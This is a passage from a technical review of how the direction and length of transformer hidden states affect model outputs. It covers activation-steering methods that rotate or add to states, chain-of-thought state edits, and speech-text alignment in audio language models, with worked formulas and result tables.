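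The argument does apply to a model without a final normalization. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) proves that training such a model pushes the length of the last state upwards, because longer states make correct predictions more confident. With a final normalization, rescaling the last state cannot reduce the loss, so this pressure disappears.

Models with a final normalization can still adjust their certainty through length, but only by changing direction as well. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes "confidence neurons", which add long vectors in directions that barely affect the output of the matrix W. Suppose the third coordinate has no effect on that output and the state is (6, 8, 0), with length 10. Adding (0, 0, 17.3) doubles the length to 20. After normalization, the first two coordinates are half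 as large as they would have been, which halves the part of each logit that depends on the state and makes the model less certain. The longer state flattens the probabilities here, whereas in Haim and McNamee's formula it sharpens them.

Researchers looking for directions also need to know whether their final state comes from before or after the final normalization. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched both states for a direction linked to refusal. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.49, and the one from before normalization had about half the causal effect of the other.

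### Normalizing the final state twice

This confusion is easy to make because the last hidden state that common software returns has already passed through the final normalization. In an early version of their study of factual errors, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) normalized that state a second time, and they report that this changed which token scored highest. Across eight models, the top token matched the model's own choice in 16% to 88% of 50 test questions, compared with 96% to 100% after they corrected the mistake.

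A second normalization applies the learned gains again, which changes the vector's direction. It would do no harm if it only reset the length. With gains of 2 and 0.5, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) after one pass and about (2.74, 0.17) after two. Its angle from the first axis falls from 45 degrees to 14 after the first pass and to less than 4 after the second.

The error affected a conclusion as well as the numbers. In the early version, Ruscio and Thompson claimed that strengthening the correct answer in the final state almost never changed what Qwen2.5-3B selected. In the revised study, the same kind of edit made the correct first token the top-ranked one in 90.7% of the model's failures. They caution that they also changed the prompts and the question set, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

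### Turning one state towards a chain of thought

Models often answer difficult questions better if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested whether changing one hidden state could replace that reasoning. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations.

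For each question, they let the model reason and saved its hidden state at every token it wrote. They then inserted these states, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt to give only the answer. A state counted as "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

From the averages of the two groups, c⁺ for recovering and c⁻ for failed, they built a target for each question:

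d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

They turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, kept its length and let the model continue. In one example, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama answered 121 without the edit, but with the edit it added 21 and 50 to get 71.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also stopped the turn partway. In other tests, they inserted the target itself, scaled to different multiples of the length of c⁺. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

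| Last state of the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46 | 52 |
| A quarter of the turn | 54 | 56 |
| Half of the turn | 71 | 67 |
| Three-quarters of the turn | 85 | 86 |
| Full turn | 85 | 86 |
| Target at 0.25 times the length of c⁺ | 70 | 60 |
| Target at 0.5 times | 83 | 83 |
| Target at the same length | 85 | 87 |
| Target at twice the length | 84 | 87 |
| Target at 4 times | 84 | 86 |

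For comparison, writing out the reasoning gave 69% in Llama and 77% in Qwen, and used about ten times as many tokens as the full turn.

Accuracy depended far more on direction than on length, and the size of the edits cannot explain the difference. Quadrupling a vector's length moves it by three times its original length, which is further than any turn can move it, yet accuracy changed by only one point. Stopping the turn halfway moved the vector less but lowered accuracy by 14 points in Llama and 19 in Qwen.

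Only the shortest version of the target did much worse. Mehrafarin and Konstas think it was too small to have its full effect, which is consistent with later updates turning a short vector further than a long one. However, they made the edit with just two layers remaining in each model, and rescaling a state in an early layer could do more harm.

Turning the state once also worked better than turning it repeatedly. A single turn of the last prompt state towards c⁺ gave 80% in Llama and 82% in Qwen, while turning the state at every generated token gave at best 53% and 59%. A full turn at every token reduced both models to 6%. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the repeated edits override the model's own computation. A full turn at every token would also give the last two layers nearly the same input at each step, so the model could hardly move from one part of an answer to the next.

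The method needs the correct answer to label the states, so the high accuracies don't mean that it can answer new questions. On a yes-or-no question, a state could count as recovering just because it makes the model say "yes". When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than without an edit. The comparison between direction and length is still useful, because every version in the table used the same information about the answer.

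### How far a typo turns a vector

Typing errors in the input also change a hidden state's direction much more than its length. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the hidden states before and after. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the hidden state at the misspelt token turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same.

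A turn of that size moves a vector by 0.73 to 0.94 times its length. Moving it the same distance by changing only its length would stretch it to between 1.73 and 1.94 times its original length or shrink it to between 27% and 6%.

These turns are much larger than the 14-degree turns that ruined Pythia's predictions, yet people and models usually understand a misspelt word. Vardhan and Teja turned the vectors of all tokens at eight layers in random directions, whereas a typo changes one token and the model can still use the correct words around it. David and colleagues found that the effect on later tokens fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

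## Steering by rotation, and whether to keep the length fixed

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs, for example to make its answers more truthful or more positive in tone. The usual method adds the same concept vector to every hidden state, which changes both direction and length. Several newer methods rotate the hidden state but keep its length fixed, because their designers expect changes in length to damage the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested that expectation in seven language models. Keeping the length fixed hardly mattered for small rotations, and for large rotations, making the hidden state somewhat longer did less damage than keeping its length fixed.

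### What adding a vector does

Researchers usually build a concept vector by running a model on examples with and without the concept, averaging the hidden states of each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Aparin and Gaintseva used 256 pairs of examples for each concept.

Let w be the resulting direction, with length 1, and θ the angle between w and a hidden state h. Adding a vector s times as long as h gives

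h′ = h + s‖h‖w, with ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2s cos θ + s²).

The state turns towards w by an angle φ, where

tan φ = s sin θ / (1 + s cos θ).

The table gives the turn and the change in length for three starting angles.

| s | θ = 60° | θ = 90° | θ = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9°, × 1.11 | 11°, × 1.02 | 11°, × 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 19°, × 1.32 | 27°, × 1.12 | 30°, × 0.87 |
| 1 | 30°, × 1.73 | 45°, × 1.41 | 60°, × 1.00 |
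| 2 | 41°, × 2.65 | 63°, × 2.24 | 90°, × 1.73 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the middle column is the most typical. In that column, a weak addition turns the state almost without changing its length. With s = 0.2, the state turns by 11 degrees and gets only 2% longer, while with s = 1 it turns by 45 degrees and gets 41% longer. If the state points away from the concept, addition can shorten it.

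An added vector of fixed length, like a block's update, turns a short hidden state further than a long one. Since hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, a steering strength that suits one layer can be far too weak or too strong at another. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) gives this sensitivity as a reason for rotating hidden states instead of adding a vector to them.

### Restoring the length after addition

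The simplest way to remove the change in length is to rescale the vector after adding to it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, do this at every layer and token position:

h′ = (h + λv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖.

Here v is the steering vector for the layer and λ sets its strength. Rescaling doesn't affect the direction, so the state still turns by the angle φ given above.

To build the steering vector v, they take 50 examples and find the three input tokens in each that push the model most strongly towards the preferred answer, and the three that push it most strongly towards the other one. They then mask each group and measure how the last token's hidden state changes. The main axis of these changes across the examples is v.

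On MMLU, ordinary addition lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 17.78%, while Nguyen and colleagues' method lowered it by 0.12%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling, because the two methods also use different steering vectors.

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of rescaling by adding the same vector at one layer with and without it. They found similar perplexity and task scores across the strengths they tried. In a pre-norm model, both versions give the next block the same input, so a large difference could only develop later. Rescaling might matter more when a method edits every layer. If nothing else changed the length, a 2% increase at each of 32 layers would compound to 88%.

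### Rotation in a fixed plane

Angular Steering rotates only the part of a hidden state that lies in a chosen plane. Vu and Nguyen calculate a concept direction at many points in the model and use the one most similar to the others as the plane's first axis, b₁. For the second axis, b₂, they find the direction along which these concept directions vary most across layers, then remove its component along b₁ so that the axes are perpendicular. Both axes have length 1.

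Let p be the projection of h onto the plane. To steer the state to an angle ψ within the plane, they replace p with a vector of the same length at that angle:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos ψ · b₁ + sin ψ · b₂).

For example, let h = (3, 4, 12) and let the first two coordinates form the plane. Then p = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Steering to 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 12), and steering to 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12). Both results have length 13, the same as h.

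Rotating a state by ψ within the plane usually turns the whole vector by less than ψ, because the part outside the plane stays fixed. For example, half a turn within the plane takes (3, 4, 12) to (−3, −4, 12), but the whole vector turns by only about 45 degrees because most of its length lies outside the plane. The largest possible turn is 2 arcsin(‖p‖/‖h‖).

As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated states in a random plane and found little or no effect on the target behaviour in five of six models. But a vector with 4,096 coordinates has, on average, only about 2% of its length in a random plane, so the largest possible turn there is about 2.5 degrees. The control probably turned the states much less than the real edit did. A control that turned them by the same amount would show more clearly whether the choice of plane matters.

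The rotation is applied after each normalization step, to the copy of the hidden embedding that goes into an attention or MLP block. A change in length would therefore reach the block, so preserving length has a clearer purpose here than in the residual stream.

Vu and Nguyen steered refusal and emotional tone in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested general ability on benchmarks of only 100 questions each. They used an adaptive version of the method, which rotates a hidden state only if its component along b₁ is positive. Scores mostly didn't drop at any angle, though Qwen2.5-3B did worse at about a third of the angles.

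Without the adaptive condition, the models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle. Two 3-billion-parameter models often failed to, and sometimes switched languages. The formula preserved length with or without the condition, so a fixed length alone did not keep the smaller models stable. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have several features entangled in the same plane.

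### A disputed proof about length

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, explain such breakdowns differently. They claim that Angular Steering's formula does not preserve length, and that the resulting distortion harms the model. The algebra contradicts them. Let q = h − p be the part of the state outside the plane. The formula leaves q alone and replaces p with a vector of equal length in the same plane, so

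‖h′‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖²

at every angle. This requires b₁ and b₂ to have length 1 and be at right angles, and both papers construct them that way.

The error is in the last step of their proof of Proposition 1. They set the angle to 0 and show that the formula returns h unchanged only if p already points along b₁. They then infer that a changed vector must have a changed length. The step from (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12) is a counterexample, since both vectors have length 13. They also assume that an angle of 0 should leave the state unchanged, whereas in Angular Steering it is a position the state should move to.

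Angular Steering and Selective Steering both preserve length, but Angular Steering turns the in-plane part of a hidden state *to* a set angle, while Selective Steering turns it *by* one. Suppose two states are (3, 4, 12) and (−5, 0, 12), and the first two coordinates lie in the plane. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3, 12) and (0, −5, 12), which are still different. Turning both to 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12) in each case, so Angular Steering can destroy the information that distinguished two states without changing their lengths.

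Dang and Ngo also edit fewer layers, choosing only those where the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts have opposite signs along the concept direction. The table shows accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with each method set to the angle that changed the target behaviour most.

| Model | No steering | Angular | Adaptive Angular | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
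| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 46% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 0% | 93% | 93% |

Selective Steering clearly preserved general ability best, but the results are evidence against length being the reason. The adaptive version of Angular Steering uses the same formula as the ordinary version and differs only in which states it edits. If the formula's effect on length had caused the collapse of Gemma 2 9B, the adaptive version should have harmed the model too, at least wherever it edited a state. But it may have edited few states here, since mathematics problems have little to do with the target behaviour.

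The complete failure of Gemma 2 9B is also hard to reconcile with Vu and Nguyen's report that models of that size produced coherent text at every angle. The two teams' implementations may have differed.

Dang and Ngo also measured the perplexity of the generated text at 36 angles. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity never exceeded their threshold of 2.0 with Selective Steering in eight models, but often did with both versions of Angular Steering.

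Low perplexity on generated text does not prove quality, because a model that repeats one phrase can also score well. Their measure of repetition is therefore useful evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, 82% of four-token sequences were repeats under Angular Steering, compared with 2% under Selective Steering. This result supports their method, but not their claim about length.

### Rotation along the arc

Instead of choosing a plane in advance, You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, turn each state directly towards the concept direction w, along the shortest arc between them. If u is the state's direction and θ its angle to w, the result is

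h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) · u + sin(tθ) · w] / sin θ.

The number t sets the fraction of the turn toward w. At t = 0 the state is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points along w. Setting t = 1 is the same operation as angle projection, with a concept direction in place of the text vector. If u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), t = 0.5 gives (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1.

You and colleagues choose t separately for each token. In their tests on truthfulness, w points from false answers towards true ones, and a state that points away from w gets a larger turn. They first calculate

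δ = −tanh(κ cos θ),

which is close to 1 for a state pointing firmly away from w and close to −1 for one pointing firmly towards it. The constant κ sets how quickly δ changes with the angle. If δ is below a threshold β, the state stays unchanged. Otherwise

t = α (δ − β) / (1 − β),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With κ = 20, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8, a state whose cosine with w is −0.05 has δ = 0.76 and makes about 53% of the turn.

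They compared the method with ordinary addition on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The "written answers" columns show the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, written answers | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.16 | 48.24 | 39.15 | 74.40 |
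| Addition | 40.54 | 49.66 | 43.22 | 67.95 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.17 | 54.63 | 51.59 | 77.84 |

You et al. attribute the advantage to keeping the length fixed. They write that adding vectors consistently degrades written answers, but it slightly improved them in Llama. Their method also adjusts the rotation for each token, which ordinary addition doesn't do, so we can't tell from the table how much the fixed length contributed.

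They also tested a version that turns every token by the same fraction, and measured how much each edit reduced the variety of the hidden states. At equal reductions, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher than addition on multiple-choice questions. That comparison removes the gate, but rotation and addition still turn individual tokens by different amounts.

As further evidence, they found that the average lengths of hidden states for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer. Length is therefore little help in telling whether an answer is true, but this doesn't show that changing it is harmful.

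Preserving length also did not prevent excessive steering. The table shows the effect of raising α at one layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model without instruction training.

| α | Multiple choice, first measure | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.05 | 37.85 | 95.76 | 36.24 |
| 0.5 | 33.90 | 59.20 | 91.71 | 54.29 |
| 0.7 | 41.62 | 86.10 | 42.84 | 36.88 |
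| 1.0 | 46.15 | 96.93 | 11.73 | 11.37 |

At full strength, nearly all the written answers were truthful, but only about one in eight was informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it makes no false claim. The multiple-choice score kept rising throughout, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the drop in informative answers.

### How much lengths vary, and what probes find

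Rotation methods are often based on the idea that hidden states lie close to a sphere and that their direction carries information. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both parts of this idea in four Llama models, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

They measured variation in length as the standard deviation divided by the mean, on ten kinds of text. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a concept from a hidden state. One probe received the full state, another only its direction, and another only its length. The concepts came from a set of toxic and non-toxic comments, two sets of film reviews, and TruthfulQA. The table gives the variation at the layer three-quarters of the way through each model and the probes' accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

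| Model | Variation, last prompt token | Variation, all prompt tokens | Variation, generated tokens | Probe, full state | Probe, direction | Probe, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% | 81% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 126% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% | 87% | 86% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% | 88% | 88% | 49% |
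| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% | 77% | 78% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% | 82% | 82% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 53% | 100% | 21% | 68% | 67% | 50% |

Lengths at the last prompt token were fairly uniform in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma, whose figure ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the cause is the extra normalization Gemma 2 applies to the output of each block. But Gemma 2 was the only one of the seven models with that design, so other differences between the model families could also be the cause.

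The figures for all prompt tokens are very large mostly because the first token's embedding is very long in Llama and Qwen. Giving all tokens the same length, instead of keeping each token's own, would therefore shrink the first token's embedding drastically.

Removing length changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point in every combination of model and dataset. Probes that received only length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. This also held in Gemma, even though its lengths varied most.

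These results are good evidence that the four concepts depend on direction. But a linear probe given just the length can only separate long embeddings from short ones, so it would miss a concept associated with medium lengths. A probe also cannot show how the model would respond to a change in length. Testing that requires editing the length.

### Equal cosines at different lengths

Aparin and Gaintseva therefore compared six edits at that same layer. Write a hidden state as

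x = r (c w + √(1 − c²) v),

where r is its length, c its cosine with the concept direction w, and v a direction at right angles to w. The target cosine is γ.

| Edit | Result | Length | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + aw | Changes | Varies between tokens |
| Addition with length restored | r (x + aw) / ‖x + aw‖ | Kept | Varies between tokens |
| Matched addition | x + aw, with a chosen for each token | Changes | γ |
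| Rotation to a set cosine | r (γw + √(1 − γ²) v) | Kept | γ |
| Rotation by a set angle | x turned towards w by the same angle for every token | Kept | Varies between tokens |
| Scaled rotation | b times the rotation to a set cosine | Multiplied by b | γ |

For the edits whose cosine varies, they chose the strength that made the average cosine equal to γ.

Matched addition and rotation to a set cosine are the most informative pair, because they give every token exactly the same direction and differ only in length. To reach the target, matched addition uses

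a = r (γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

It doesn't alter the part of the state at right angles to w, which has length r√(1 − c²). In the result, this part must make up a share √(1 − γ²) of the total length, so

‖y‖ / r = √((1 − c²) / (1 − γ²)),

where y is the edited state. For a state that starts at right angles to w, a target cosine of 0.3 makes the vector 5% longer, and a target of 0.7 makes it 40% longer. Rotation to 0.7 keeps the total length and instead shrinks the rest of the state to 71% of its original size.

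At low targets, the two edits had similar effects. At high targets, which require large turns, matched addition usually gave much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than the edit that strictly preserved length, although their effects on the concept itself were similar on average.

Scaled rotation tests the effect of length even more directly. Aparin and Gaintseva held the direction fixed and multiplied the length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. They measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided it by the perplexity of the unedited model. The table gives the turn for a state that starts at right angles to w. Its last two columns give the change in the target behaviour in percentage points.

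| Target cosine | Turn | Perplexity ratio, × 0.9 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | Behaviour, × 1.0 | Behaviour, × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Lengthening the vector by 20% cut the average perplexity ratio at the highest target by a factor of 1.8, with little effect on the target behaviour. At a cosine of 0.7, the longest vector gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 cases in the paper's table, and at 0.5 it did so in 62. At 0.1, the two shorter lengths most often gave the lowest perplexity. The paper describes an experiment with seven models, four datasets and two folds, which would make 56 cases rather than 70.

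The practical benefit is small, however, because lengthening the vector helps mainly where the model is already badly damaged. Turning to a cosine of 0.7 adds about 5.0 to the loss, and lengthening the vector removes only about 0.6, which leaves perplexity at 83.5 times the baseline. A target cosine of 0.3 gave nearly the same gain in the target behaviour as 0.5 with far less damage, so choosing a smaller turn would help much more than correcting the length after a large one. The 70-billion-parameter model was even more sensitive. At a cosine of 0.7, its perplexity was 453 times the baseline, which fell to 282 times with the longer vector.

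Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length reflects how much information a token's vector can hold, so a strongly steered vector needs extra length to keep its content other than the steered concept. But the ratio of the concept to that other content depends only on direction, which was the same at every length.

A more specific explanation is that lengthening the vector reduces the weight of later blocks' outputs in the sum. After a large turn, those outputs are probably poor because the blocks receive inputs unlike those in training. This would explain why a shorter vector did worse and why length hardly mattered after small turns. If this is right, lengthening should help more when more blocks follow the edit. The study couldn't test this because it edited only one layer in each model.

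The path of the turn also matters, because two edits can match in length and concept strength but do different amounts of damage. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and the cosine with w fixed but rotated the rest of the state by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average compared with the direct turn, and MMLU accuracy fell by just over one point.

The results for ordinary addition are harder to explain. Restoring the embedding's length after the addition changed little, even at high average cosines, although the same kind of length difference had a large effect when matched addition was compared with rotation. In a blog post about the study, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) instead write that restoring the length makes generation quality worse.

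Rotation by a set angle gave much higher perplexity than addition with restored length, although both preserve length exactly. This may be partly because the first token's embedding is very long. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns it, while rotation by a set angle and edits that set the same cosine everywhere turn it as far as any other token. If the perplexity test included edits to the first token, they may account for some of the damage at high targets. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unedited would show how much.

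## Why the same edit helps one model and harms another

Turning three speech vectors per question towards the text raised accuracy by 5.1 points in the fully tuned Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by 3.6 points in the fully tuned Llama3.1-8B. Poor alignment, the training method, the number of edited positions and vector length might each explain part of this difference, but none fits the results from all five edited models. Several of the accuracy changes are small enough to be due to chance.

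### Similar vectors, different answers

Angle projection can repair an error only if the speech vectors point the wrong way. Hsu and colleagues studied two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, in which this may not be the main fault. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a question's speech vectors with the pattern among its text vectors and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. In both models, speech and text differed in the early layers but became similar across a broad band of middle layers.

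The difference in answers appeared later. Hsu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni the 1,000 BBH reasoning questions in both forms and took the hidden state at the last prompt position in every layer. They applied the model's final normalization and output matrix to each state, then converted the scores of the two possible answers to probabilities. The margin is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one.

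Over the last six of the 28 layers, the average text margin was 0.135 higher than the average speech margin on the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only as text. On the 107 questions that it answered correctly only as speech, the average speech margin was 0.230 higher. The text margin minus the speech margin therefore differs by 0.365 between the two groups, with a 95% interval from 0.287 to 0.443.

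Part of this result is expected because the questions were sorted by whether speech or text produced the right answer, and the form that did should support that answer more strongly near the output. The more useful finding is that the margins separated after the middle layers, where speech and text had already become similar. An early error could still be the cause if its effect on the answer takes many layers to appear.

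MiniCPM-o showed a weaker version of the pattern. On BBH questions that it answered correctly from text but not from speech, the right answer led by an average of 1.92 logits with text input and 0.45 with speech. The average lead with speech was still positive, and some of these answers may have been marked wrong only because the model broke the required answer format.

Speech vectors can have high CKA with text vectors and still point in different directions. If we rotated all the speech vectors together, their similarities to one another would stay the same, and so would CKA, but their cosines with the text vectors could fall to zero. The later layers have fixed weights and would process the rotated vectors differently. Qwen2.5-Omni might therefore still have differences in direction for angle projection to correct, and measuring cosines at matched positions would show how large they are.

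If the fault arises late, editing the question's words should help little, and editing the last prompt position should help more. Nobody has tried angle projection on Qwen2.5-Omni or compared edits at these two positions. Hsu and colleagues did make the model's last layers concentrate their attention on fewer speech positions. This widened the logit gap between the two answer codes by 0.008 to 0.033, but did not reliably favour the correct one.

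Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's gap between text and speech accuracy on BBH came from one kind of question, in which people accuse each other of lying. The model answered 89.6% of these correctly as text and 52.0% as speech, but it had no gap on navigation questions. Whisper got 9.7% of the words wrong in the liar questions, compared with about 3% in the others, perhaps because the liar questions contain so many names. However, a pipeline that passed Whisper's transcripts to the same language model correctly answered 181 of the 233 questions that the model got wrong when given speech directly, so the recordings evidently contained enough information to answer most of them.

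### Weak alignment in Qwen2-Audio

Hsu and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In "decision instability", speech and text become similar but support the answer differently. In "representation failure", they never become similar in the middle layers. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Gap on SpeechMMLU | Gap on BBH | Similarity in middle layers | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
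| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear | Decision instability |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear | Decision instability |
| LLaMA-Omni | About 58.8 | About 12.1 | Broad, in most layers | Intermediate |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | Absent | Representation failure |

In layers 10 to 21 of Qwen2-Audio, CKA never exceeded 0.07 on SpeechMMLU or 0.13 on BBH. For spoken SpeechMMLU questions, the model gave the right option a probability of 0.24 to 0.27 at every layer, about chance for four options. For written questions, the probability reached 0.45. On BBH, both speech and text stayed near chance, so the small gap between them doesn't indicate success.

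Qwen2-Audio is the only model that both Hsu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues studied. Angle projection improved its score by at most 0.9 points, or five questions, even though the model had the widest gap on sd-qa. Editing the whole path worked slightly worse than editing three positions, even though the misalignment was widespread. If weak alignment caused the model's errors, angle projection should have helped it more than it helped any other model, and editing the whole path should have worked better.

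This is evidence against weak alignment as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. The edits left most speech positions unchanged, and a poorly aligned model may also match words to positions poorly. Measures of alignment also disagree. Xiang and colleagues found nearly as orderly a path in Qwen2-Audio as in their own models. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured CKA where speech enters the language model and found 0.41 for Qwen2-Audio, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for three other public models. Qwen2-Audio's alignment therefore looks ordinary at the input and poor in the middle layers. Repeating the edit at several known layers would show whether angle projection helps more where alignment is worse.

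### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Xiang and colleagues suggest that LoRA preserves text representations better than full fine-tuning. If so, angle projection should help LoRA models more, because the text vectors it copies from are better. This held in Llama, where only the LoRA version improved, but not in Qwen, where both versions improved and the fully fine-tuned one improved more.

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* attributes the shortfall of speech models to forgotten text ability and misalignment between speech and text. Angle projection can only address misalignment, since a model's text vectors cannot restore answers lost to forgetting. This fits the result for the fully tuned Llama, which answered just 41% of the written sd-qa questions. But the fully tuned Qwen gained the most from the edit, even though it answered only 44%.

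The size of the gap predicts the results somewhat better. Among the four models that Xiang and colleagues trained, the fully tuned Llama had the narrowest gap on sd-qa and lost accuracy, while the fully tuned Qwen had the widest gap and gained the most accuracy. The two LoRA models fell in between in both gap size and accuracy change. Qwen2-Audio, whose gap was more than twice as wide as any of these, clearly does not fit the pattern.

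Part of the relation may also be an artefact. If a model's unedited speech score happens to be unusually low, the gap looks wide, and almost any change to the model is likely to raise the score. This may be true of the fully tuned Qwen. Its last checkpoint was one of its weaker ones on speech, and it was the only model that also improved under norm matching.

Editing all five checkpoints of each model, not only the last, would show whether the difference between the two Llama versions is stable or specific to one point in training. Training each version several times from different random seeds would be a stronger test but would take much more compute.

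### The number of edited positions

Editing every position on the alignment path could correct more words than editing only the three worst-aligned positions, but it could also damage words that the model had processed correctly. If the damage usually outweighed the benefit, editing the whole path would do worse. With angle projection, editing the whole path did worse in both LoRA models and Qwen2-Audio, by eight to ten questions each, but slightly better in the two fully tuned models.

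The extra positions already resemble the text more closely, so the edit turns them less and corrects less. It still replaces anything in them that the text vector lacks. A spoken word covers several positions, and their vectors may represent different parts of that word or of the next one. Giving one of these vectors the direction of the whole word could then remove information that later layers need. Repeated edits also did worse than a single edit in Mehrafarin and Konstas's chain-of-thought experiments, though those experiments edited generated tokens rather than a question.

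Editing three positions lowered the fully tuned Llama's accuracy more than editing the whole path, so the number of edits can't explain the loss. A better test would edit one position, then two, and so on, starting with the worst aligned. Editing the three best-aligned positions, and separately three random ones, would show whether it matters which positions are edited or only how many.

### Normalization and vector length

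All five edited models normalize before each block, and the two versions of Llama have the same architecture. The placement of the normalization step therefore cannot explain these results, though it could affect how models respond to an edit. Architecture may matter more in comparisons with other models, such as Gemma 2, whose vector lengths vary unusually widely, or TinyLlama, where changes in length did more damage than changes in direction.

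Typical embedding lengths also differ a good deal between models, but this should not matter much by itself, since multiplying every vector and update in a model by ten would leave all the angles unchanged. The ratio of speech embedding length to text embedding length does matter, even for angle projection.

The same edit can help one model and harm another because the edited vector keeps its old length. Suppose that the speech vector is 45 times as long as the text vector, the largest ratio that Hsu and colleagues found in Qwen2-Audio. An update perpendicular to the text vector and of the same length turns the text vector by 45 degrees, but it turns the edited speech vector by only 1.3 degrees. The edited vector would therefore start in the right direction but turn much less than the text vector in later layers.

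This could explain why angle projection barely helped Qwen2-Audio, although the ratio was below 1 at some blocks and nobody knows which layer the edit used. If the explanation is right, copying both direction and length should help much more than copying direction alone. Xiang and colleagues do not report results for that combination, though testing it would need no new method. If the combination also failed to help, a length mismatch at the edited positions could not be the reason angle projection barely helped.

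Embedding length might also differ between the two Llama versions, because full fine-tuning can change the learned gains of the normalization steps, which LoRA leaves unchanged. Comparing the ratio of speech to text lengths in both versions would show whether training had changed it.

### How many answers an edit changes

Xiang and colleagues do not report how many answers each edit corrected and how many it made wrong, but experiments by Hsu and colleagues give a rough idea. In tests of Qwen2.5-Omni, they played the BBH questions 20% faster, trimmed the silences, or merged similar speech vectors inside the model.

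| Change to the speech input | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played 20% faster | 151 | 129 | +22 |
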